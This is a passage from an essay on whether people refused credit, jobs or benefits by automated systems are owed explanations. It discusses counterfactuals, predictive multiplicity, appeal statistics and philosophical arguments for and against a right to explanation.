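Their argument about anchors is weaker. One of their trees refused everyone who wanted a loan for more than 31 months and whose current account fell into certain categories. Suppose somebody believes that good savings are enough to justify approving such a loan. Ten people in the training data had the required savings but met the tree's conditions for refusal, so if the belief is right, the tree was wrong about those ten. Freiesleben and colleagues again conclude only that there is an error nearby. That is true for a refused applicant who lacks the savings. But if she has them, and they are sufficient, her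 own refusal was wrong. She would still have to prove that they are sufficient, which is hard because large debts can outweigh good savings, and an anchor doesn't help her prove it.

An error nearby is therefore a reason to look more closely, but a weak one, because most models are wrong about somebody.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision: equally good models that give different results for the person, wrong data, and facts that the model didn't take as input.

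Disagreement between equally good models is called *predictive multiplicity*. When the lender trains its ensemble, some choices are arbitrary, such as the starting point for the software's random numbers. Suppose it repeats the training 100 times, changing only such choices, and all 100 ensembles perform about equally well. For this applicant, 70 refuse and 30 approve. If she should be approved, 70 of them are wrong, and if she should be refused, 30 are. Either way, an ensemble picked at random from the 100 has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

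chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

The lender has to draw the models at random and without looking at her file, or it could pick ones that agree with its decision. Even then, the result is less decisive than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The smaller share can never exceed 50%, so it can't show that a refusal was probably wrong, and in this example most of the models support the lender. Disagreement among the models is still a good reason for a person to review the case. Agreement doesn't prove the decision right, because all the models learned from the same records and may share the faults in them.

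Wrong data give the applicant a stronger case. If she proves that the missed payment belongs to someone else, the lender can rerun the scorecard and get 350 points. The lender could dispute that result only by questioning its own model. But not every correction changes the outcome. If she has lived at her address for three years instead of two, she gets 320 points and is still refused. To find out which corrections matter, she needs to see her data and try other values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if* access.

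The model may also lack a feature for a relevant fact. Suppose 400 of the applicant's 900 euros in monthly debt payments go towards a car loan that ends next month. The scorecard calculated her points correctly, but it doesn't include when debts end. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They offer a proof that decisions based on more facts are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on fewer, provided the predictions are as good as the facts allow. The proof counts wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally, which suits a threshold of 50%. With a threshold of 90%, extra facts reduce the expected cost of the lender's errors but not necessarily their number.

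The lender usually has no model that includes the new fact, so the applicant has to argue that the fact makes a difference. She will also mention only facts that help her, and a sensible lender will take that into account.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people a right to all this evidence, partly because Article 22(3) lets them express their point of view. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. It has accepted that a counterfactual may be enough to explain a credit profile, so a lender could comply with the law while giving the applicant little evidence for contesting the decision.

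### Which faults a counterfactual can reveal

Huang and Grote are somewhat more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They consider information good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error, so that the organisation ought to review the decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify reversing it. Huang and Grote also include discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside.

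Counterfactuals help most in cases of discrimination. If a candidate rejected by an employer's model would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has strong grounds for a complaint. It doesn't matter if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have got him the interview.

Kyle Behm's case was harder. Employers rejected Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after personality tests, and a lawsuit claimed that the tests excluded people with certain mental health conditions. He needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. But he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and that it didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another candidate with the same counterfactual might have had no such reports.

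Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but accept a white man with an otherwise identical file. With ten features that the employer is not allowed to use, each with two possible values, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

Huang and Grote's second kind of failure occurs when a model applies a pattern that holds for most people to someone it doesn't fit. They imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can use the counterfactual "if you were not vegan, the model would not have predicted fatigue" to see that the reasoning doesn't fit him, but only if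 he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own illness.

Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. On the scorecard, the nearest approved file had an income of 2,800 euros. If the lender told the applicant only that, she wouldn't learn that her file includes a missed payment that isn't hers. She would see the error immediately in a list of the four facts on file. Most people in the British credit experiment spotted a false entry that way.

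### Who chooses the questions

The lender writes the explanation and, as Bordt and colleagues warned, can pick whichever of the many true counterfactuals suits it. It could choose a harmless one, such as the higher income. Huang and Grote call this self-interested choice *explanation hacking*. Selbst and Barocas raise the related objection that counterfactual advice takes the rules as given and shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the people who designed the system to the people it affects.

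Huang and Grote would let the applicant choose the counterfactuals herself by querying the model a limited number of times. She could remove the missed payment, change her age, or test anything else she finds suspicious. Queries are limited because outsiders could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information. How well the limit protects against this depends on the model. With the scorecard, she could work out the whole rule from her own score and four well-chosen queries, though the lender's letter already disclosed it. With an ensemble of 31,500 questions, she would learn very little about the model from a few dozen queries.

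A person who wants to challenge a decision may not know what to ask. Behm knew about his illness but might not have realised that it was relevant to a personality test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier disputes. They would know what to ask, as a doctor does when a patient has an unexplained headache. Huang and Grote admit that this would be expensive, and they leave open how much cost is reasonable. They also admit that people who learn how a model works can adapt to it, and that this is easier for those who are already well off.

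Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes a more detailed version with 50 queries, which people could request within 30 days of the decision. The organisation would have to test the version of the model it had used. In one example, a hiring model gives Maria, 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. The difference gives her something specific to ask about, but it doesn't yet prove age discrimination, because the model may score a CV unreliably when it combines a later graduation date with jobs from the 1990s. A dishonest employer could make the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart also wants regulators to run unannounced tests.

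### What else a challenge needs

An applicant can have a good explanation and still get nowhere. Stewart lists five ways in which challenges fail:

- the person gets no reasons,
- she gets reasons but no evidence to check them with,
- she has evidence but nowhere to take it,
- a reviewer hears her case but has no standards for deciding it,
- she wins and nothing changes.

Under the GDPR, the applicant can ask for a human to intervene in a fully automated decision. How much that helps depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. To fix the missed payment, the reviewer only needs to correct the file and rerun the scorecard. For the car loan that ends next month, rerunning the scorecard will give 310 points again, so the reviewer needs the authority to depart from the score and some guidance on when to do so.

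Stewart collected 168 legal disputes about algorithms in 19 countries to see how much evidence matters. Of these, 120 had been resolved. People who had at least some evidence about how the system treated them succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), while those without it succeeded in one of 11. Once people had evidence, the quality of the organisation's explanation made hardly any difference. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

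These figures don't prove that evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers rarely take cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases are more likely to obtain evidence. One person did all the coding, and very few cases lacked evidence. The Houston teachers even did well by arguing that they couldn't check their scores, although that argument may not work against a private lender.

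Some of the successful cases depended on information that no explanation of a single decision would contain. A US agency won a $365,000 settlement from iTutorGroup by comparing results across applicants, which showed that the company's hiring software had filtered out older people. However, claimants in six cases against online platforms lost despite having full access to evidence about the algorithms, because US law protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

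### How often people challenge decisions and win

Court cases are a tiny share of all disputes. Health insurance and social media have better figures, but these mix automated decisions with human ones, and neither field is much like credit.

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans within the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people. They often require approval before treatment, and some insurers use AI to review the requests. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals, about 380,000, succeeded at least in part. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people probably appeal when they have a good case, and some appeals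 succeed only because the doctor adds a missing document. But nearly nine in ten refusals went unchallenged, and some of those patients would surely have won an appeal.

On social media, appeals succeed less often at first. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users in the EU appealed 165 million decisions about their posts and accounts through the platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them.

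Users can also take a dispute to one of eleven certified bodies outside the platforms. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026. Where it could review the content, it overturned about three quarters of the platforms' decisions, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). This rate may be higher than 30% partly because of which disputes reach it. The service is free for users, and the platform pays the fee regardless of who wins. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, warn that the fees now encourage these bodies to handle many cases rather than handle them well.

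The procedure itself can discourage people from challenging a decision. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify complaints on Facebook and Instagram legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that Meta has four months to make it easier for users to challenge its decisions.

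An outside check may also lead an organisation to review its own decisions more carefully. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares appeals to large US insurers in 2025. The insurers reversed 67% of the appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people with low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three where a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The comparison doesn't prove that, because the patients and treatments differ across the three types of plan. A similar rule for credit would automatically send every disputed refusal that the lender upheld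 to an outside reviewer.

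## Are people owed an explanation at all?

A law can require a lender to explain its decision, but that doesn't settle whether a refused applicant would deserve an explanation without the law. Philosophers who write about this mostly agree that the lender should treat her fairly. They disagree about whether explaining the algorithm is a good way to ensure fair treatment, and about what the explanation would have to contain.

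### Rules that people can't avoid

Several later critics respond to Vredenburgh's argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). A right restricts what decision-makers may do, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest against a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

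People have an interest in *informed self-advocacy*. They need to be able to tell rule-makers what matters to them, plan to meet the rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. A loan applicant might object that her address shouldn't count, pay off some debts before she applies, or complain that the lender has misapplied its scorecard. She can do little of this without knowing roughly what the rules are.

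Vredenburgh compares people who are denied an explanation to Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the charge. Because he doesn't know what rule he is accused of breaking, he can't obey it or show that he is innocent. In a milder case, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to rate its teachers, and those who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

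The argument covers only hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid. A court qualifies because it can force people to obey, and a private organisation can qualify if it provides something people need to carry out their plans, such as credit. People at the top of these institutions have power over those below, and knowledge of the rules is spread among many employees. Vredenburgh argues that punishing people is legitimate only if they had a chance to comply, and that competition for jobs is fair only if candidates are equally able to find out what they will be judged on.

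Vredenburgh calls for structural explanations. Decision-makers owe people a high-level description of the rules, what Creel calls functional transparency, but not the code or a record of the run. They also owe people the main reasons for the rules, so the consumer in Hesse would get an answer about her flat. To plan, people need to know what generally leads to the result that the rules reward. The lender might tell the applicant that borrowers who keep their debt payments below a third of their income usually repay. This describes borrowers, not the model, and it encourages her to become more creditworthy instead of just improving a number that stands in for creditworthiness.

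One could object that people don't need an explanation, only evidence that something went wrong. Kyle Behm never received an explanation for his rejections, but a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and this was enough for a complaint. However, Behm's father was a retired lawyer who could see what the result might mean. Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's place would have complained. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that the score is a doubtful measure of it.

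### Whether the cost is tolerable

Vredenburgh considers a dilemma in which an accurate explanation of a complex model may be too hard for most people to use, while a simple one may leave out what they need. A lender could tailor the explanation to each applicant, but that could be too expensive.

The proposed solution is to explain the rules at a high level and give people free expert help in applying them to their own cases. Welfare caseworkers already do this. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which form or signature was missing.

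An Australian case shows that people can dispute a decision when they know only the general rule behind it. The government's software looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and nothing in the rest. The software would assume she earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and conclude that the government had overpaid her in the 13 when she earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people with seasonal work could dispute debts calculated this way without seeing the calculation in their own case.

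That rule was a single division, though. For complex algorithms, Vredenburgh relies on post-hoc methods and calls such explanations "both possible and cheap", but a short account of an ensemble is often unreliable for files other than the one it describes. Vredenburgh accepts that some models may allow only vague and partly inaccurate rules, and would let the stakes determine whether such rules are acceptable. An institution that imposes serious harms or decides about entitlements must not use a procedure that leaves people no chance to learn how to comply. If it distributes benefits, vaguer rules may be enough as long as all candidates can understand them equally well. A lender whose loans count as entitlements might therefore have to give up an ensemble that it can't explain.

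### Trusting a company with data

Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, start from consent. A patient who consents to an operation consents to a particular act, described in a particular way. A company that uses machine learning often can't describe in advance what it will do with people's data, because it doesn't yet know what it will infer from the data or what else it will use them for. If the value of consent depended only on what people knew beforehand, consent to such uses would be worth little.

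Kim and Routledge think a company that asks for consent under these conditions is inviting people to trust it, much like someone who makes a promise. That trust is reasonable only if people have some sign that the company will answer for what it does later, such as its readiness to explain itself. People whom the company has harmed or wronged could demand a *remedial explanation* of what happened. Anyone whose data it uses could ask for an *updating explanation* of how it has used that data, and then decide whether to keep trusting it.

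Kim and Routledge give the example of a married couple who applied for the Apple Card in 2019. The husband's credit limit was twenty times the wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Kim and Routledge argue that compensation alone wouldn't put this right, because without an explanation it is hard to tell who is responsible and what they should correct. A genuine apology also includes an account of what went wrong.

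They concede that the right loses much of its basis where consent isn't needed. A benefits office doesn't ask for consent before it calculates a payment, and under the GDPR a lender can rely on the contract instead. Vredenburgh's argument is strongest in these cases, because people have no real choice. The point about unpredictability also applies less to credit models that stop learning before they go into use. A lender can describe a fixed rule before anyone applies, though people may still wonder what else the lender will do with their data.

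The trust argument doesn't determine what a good explanation looks like. For a model that adds up weighted features, Kim and Routledge suggest naming the features with the largest impact, measured as the weight times the person's value. They expect this to reveal facts such as someone having held a credit card for an unusually short time. On the scorecard, however, the applicant's two years at her address come to only 20 points, the smallest item in her file, so they would rank last by this measure. To see that two years is short, the lender has to compare her with other people. Compared with the average applicant, she lost as many points for her time at her address as for her debts.

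### Judging the results instead

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good reasons for wanting explanations. They want to check whether decisions are fair, keep some control over their lives, and find out whether a system is harming society. But Taylor argues that explanations good enough for these purposes are hard, perhaps impossible, to get from automated systems.

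An explanation of a decision should at least name something that made a difference to it, but that often isn't enough. Suppose a lender tells someone it refused her a mortgage because she lacks a long credit history. Credit history may count because it shows how people handle credit, or because people with long histories tend to be rich. The second reason is less fair and could entrench inequality, so she also needs to know why credit history counts.

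Taylor raises three problems:

- It is unclear, and disputed, whether anyone can reliably identify the factors that made a difference in a very complex model.
- A model has no reasons of its own, and the company behind it often keeps its reasons secret.
- The right would subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, so the case for it has to be very strong.

The first problem is fairly small for a loan file, because the lender can change one fact and run the model again to see whether the decision changes. The second still leaves the lender answerable for the features and the outcome it chose to predict, even if the ensemble can't give reasons. The third is a fair warning about cost, though for about fifty years American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit.

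Taylor recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or reduces social mobility, that is reason enough to act, whatever goes on inside it. The philosopher Kate Manne similarly described misogyny in terms of what women face instead of what misogynists feel.

Outcomes are often the better evidence of discrimination against a group, as in the case against iTutorGroup, but they help an individual much less. If the lender proved that it treats men and women alike, the applicant still wouldn't know that lower debt payments would have got her the loan. Taylor admits it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect individual autonomy, and protecting autonomy was one of the main reasons for wanting explanations.

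### Too few cases for a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject the right in most cases. They consider three versions of it: a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision, a right based on the requirement that those in power justify their rules in terms citizens can accept, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole automated system. They argue that such a right is unnecessary, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from it.

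A credit applicant can look through a list of her data and spot a missed payment that isn't hers, without any explanation of the scorecard. An employer that lets a language model choose candidates can't state the principles behind a rejection, because nobody knows them. An auditor who compares thousands of files will usually find discrimination sooner than a candidate who has only her own rejection letter.

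Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but they think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right to one. Rarity alone doesn't rule out such a right. A lender doesn't know in advance which of its refusals are unjustified, so to explain only those, it would first have to find its own mistakes. Similarly, defendants have a right to a lawyer even though many would get the same verdict without one. Whether the comparison holds depends on what is at stake and how hard it is to explain every refusal.

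Karlan and Kugelberg also object that supporters of a right to explanation demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions in social and science policy. One possible reply is that a policy usually applies to everyone and people can debate it in public, while someone refused a loan must deal with the lender alone.

### When explaining makes decisions worse

Cordasco and Véliz (2026) challenge the step from self-advocacy to a general right to an explanation. An explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the criteria because nobody can specify them in advance. A tax office applies criteria that a legislature has already written, but an employer looking for someone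 to start a new department may recognise the right person without being able to list her qualities beforehand. If the employer had to choose by a list that outsiders could check, it might miss her.

Cordasco and Véliz find this trade-off in human decisions and a similar one in AI systems. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself justify a general duty to give full explanations, because such a duty would make decisions systematically worse. Legality, fairness or trust may still justify requiring full explanations in particular settings. A welfare office, for example, may owe a claimant an explanation because it has to show that it followed the law.

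Vredenburgh's compromise lets an institution keep a complex model for its accuracy and explain it with simpler rules. But if the simpler rules don't match the model, the explanation isn't reliable. If the institution changes the model to match them, it may lose accuracy.

How much accuracy a readable model loses has to be measured for each kind of decision. In credit scoring, where lenders learn the criteria from past loans, a readable model performed about as well as a complex one on the Lending Club data. The comparison should also include mistakes that people get corrected. Suppose a complex model gets 5,000 of 100,000 decisions wrong and a readable one gets 5,500 wrong. If reading the rule helped people overturn 600 wrong refusals that would otherwise have stood, the readable model would leave 4,900 errors. Nobody has shown that explanations have an effect this large, but comparing only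 the models' accuracy would not detect one.

### Human deciders are opaque too

Some critics complain of a double standard. A loan officer's stated reason may not be her real one either, and they argue that if society accepts this, it shouldn't demand more from a computer.

It doesn't follow that people are owed less of an explanation when a computer makes the decision. Vredenburgh's argument applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy or a loan officer who refuses people without giving reasons. On this view, whether an explanation is owed depends on the decision and its effect on someone's life. People don't feel wronged when a navigation app picks a route without explaining it, but a doctor who phones a patient with a grave diagnosis and hangs up has treated her badly. The treatment would be no worse if a machine had phoned her.

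People may also be less opaque than the objection assumes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, as one does when renting a home or picking a film, and then said how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the pattern in the choices. Accuracy varied a lot, but many people described their own process very well, and better than a group of decision scientists had predicted. The findings may not extend to a loan officer, who is judging a stranger's application and may have a motive to hide a prejudice.

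Giving a reason can also change what a person does next. A loan officer who tells one applicant that an old missed payment doesn't matter will probably feel bound to say the same to the next. Running SHAP on an ensemble doesn't change the ensemble, so the explanation doesn't constrain its later decisions. The lender can make up for this by treating its explanations as commitments and testing whether the model's later decisions are consistent with them.

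Kim and Routledge accept that companies using algorithms should face the same standards as everyone else. In their view, algorithms differ only in that people can't know in advance what they are consenting to.

### A justification in place of a description

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think people should be asking for "a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation". They distinguish *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, from *normative reasons*, which show that the act was right. A man who gives blood only to get a free test for an infection has a motivating reason, but not a good normative one, because he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone at risk.

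In their view, methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to give the first kind of reason for a model's output but don't. Institutions can provide the second kind without opening the model. An American appeals court, for example, asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without trying to find out what was really on the judge's mind. Patients likewise trust paracetamol because of clinical trials and regulators, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works.

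Suppose a model places a patient called Tom low on the waiting list for a kidney. Babic and colleagues would justify this by comparing how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and how long each patient would live afterwards. They would also make sure that race and religion played no part. If the list put 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young, healthy black patients, it would be hard to justify, no matter what the model had computed.

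Yet one of their own examples shows that a justification can depend on knowing the rule. To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, they imagine a simple and otherwise fair organ algorithm that lowers people's chances if they drive a red sports car. People would rightly stop trusting it if they knew this, but they could find out only by learning what the algorithm takes into account. Someone who saw only a well-argued case for Tom's place in the queue might never discover the rule about the car. The comparison with judges is also imperfect, because a judge's written reasons are the official basis of the ruling, whereas an ensemble's decision doesn't depend on what the lender writes afterwards.

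Philosophers of science distinguish the *context of discovery*, how someone arrived at a result, from the *context of justification*, the grounds for accepting it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, applies this distinction to credit scoring and places technical explanations in the context of discovery. They help developers find faults, but lawyers who saw them in earlier studies were unsure how to interpret them. A bank that sends such output to its customers formally complies with the law but leaves them no better able to act.

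Górski wants the bank to set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and to connect them with a logical argument. Following guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the bank should also say which kinds of data it used, why they are relevant, and how it used the resulting profile. For the applicant's address, it might write (the figures are invented):

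> We count time at an address because it helps us predict repayment. Among our borrowers with similar incomes and debts, 6% of those who had moved within the past three years defaulted, compared with 4% of the others. You have lived at your address for two years, which added 20 points to your score. Four years would have added 40.

The first two sentences are a justification and the last two describe the rule. The applicant can now argue that two percentage points is too small a difference to matter, which she couldn't do with a table of points. But without the last two sentences, she wouldn't know how much the address counted in her case. A justification is therefore a valuable addition to a structural explanation but a poor substitute for one.

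Górski bases part of the argument on the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the decision. On this reading, Article 86 of the AI Act no longer applies to consumer credit, because it applies only where other EU laws don't provide the same right.

The two papers disagree about who should write the justification. Górski hopes that language models constrained by fixed rules could do it. Babic and colleagues want people to do it, because weighing competing values is a moral task. Using a language model also carries a practical risk, because it can write a convincing defence of a wrong decision.

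### One decision or the whole system, public body or company

Some of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each position would have an organisation provide.

| Position | What the organisation should provide | About one decision or the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The rules, the reasons for them, and free experts | Mainly the system |
| Kim and Routledge | An account of what happened, and updates on how it uses data | Both |
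| Taylor | Decisions whose outcomes stand up to scrutiny | The system |
| Karlan and Kugelberg | In most cases, no explanation as of right | Neither, with rare exceptions for single decisions |
| Cordasco and Véliz | Full explanations where legality, fairness or trust calls for them | Depends on the ground |
| Babic and colleagues | Good moral reasons for the process or its results | Either |
| Górski | Reasons that connect the rules to the customer's case | One decision |

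None of the writers who want organisations to explain or justify themselves asks for a computational trace. Kim and Routledge say disclosing everything is unlikely to help, and Górski considers formulas and weights useless to a customer. Taylor, who would give up on explanations, also thinks a useful one would need the right level of detail for the person asking.

Huang and Grote would have different people check whether a lender should use a model at all and whether it was right to refuse a particular applicant. On the first question, the lender and the developers have to show that the model is reliable, experts check this, and the public needs assurance that they have. On the second, the applicant has to find any error herself, so an organisation can owe her information about her own file even when its model is thoroughly justified.

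On most of these views, public bodies owe people more than companies do. Huang and Grote note that a public institution may have to justify its rules with principles that citizens share, while an applicant might want a private employer to show that it ignored race and protected her privacy. Vredenburgh thinks people generally have no claim to an equal say in a company's rules, though the company should still take their interests into account.

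In Vredenburgh's argument, the line between public and private matters less than whether people can go elsewhere. If a society has many different scoring models, explaining any one of them in personal detail is less important, because an applicant can take her file to another lender with a different scorecard. She can't easily avoid a credit bureau like SCHUFA if many of the companies she deals with buy its scores, so the bureau has a stronger duty to explain itself than the lender does, though both are private companies.
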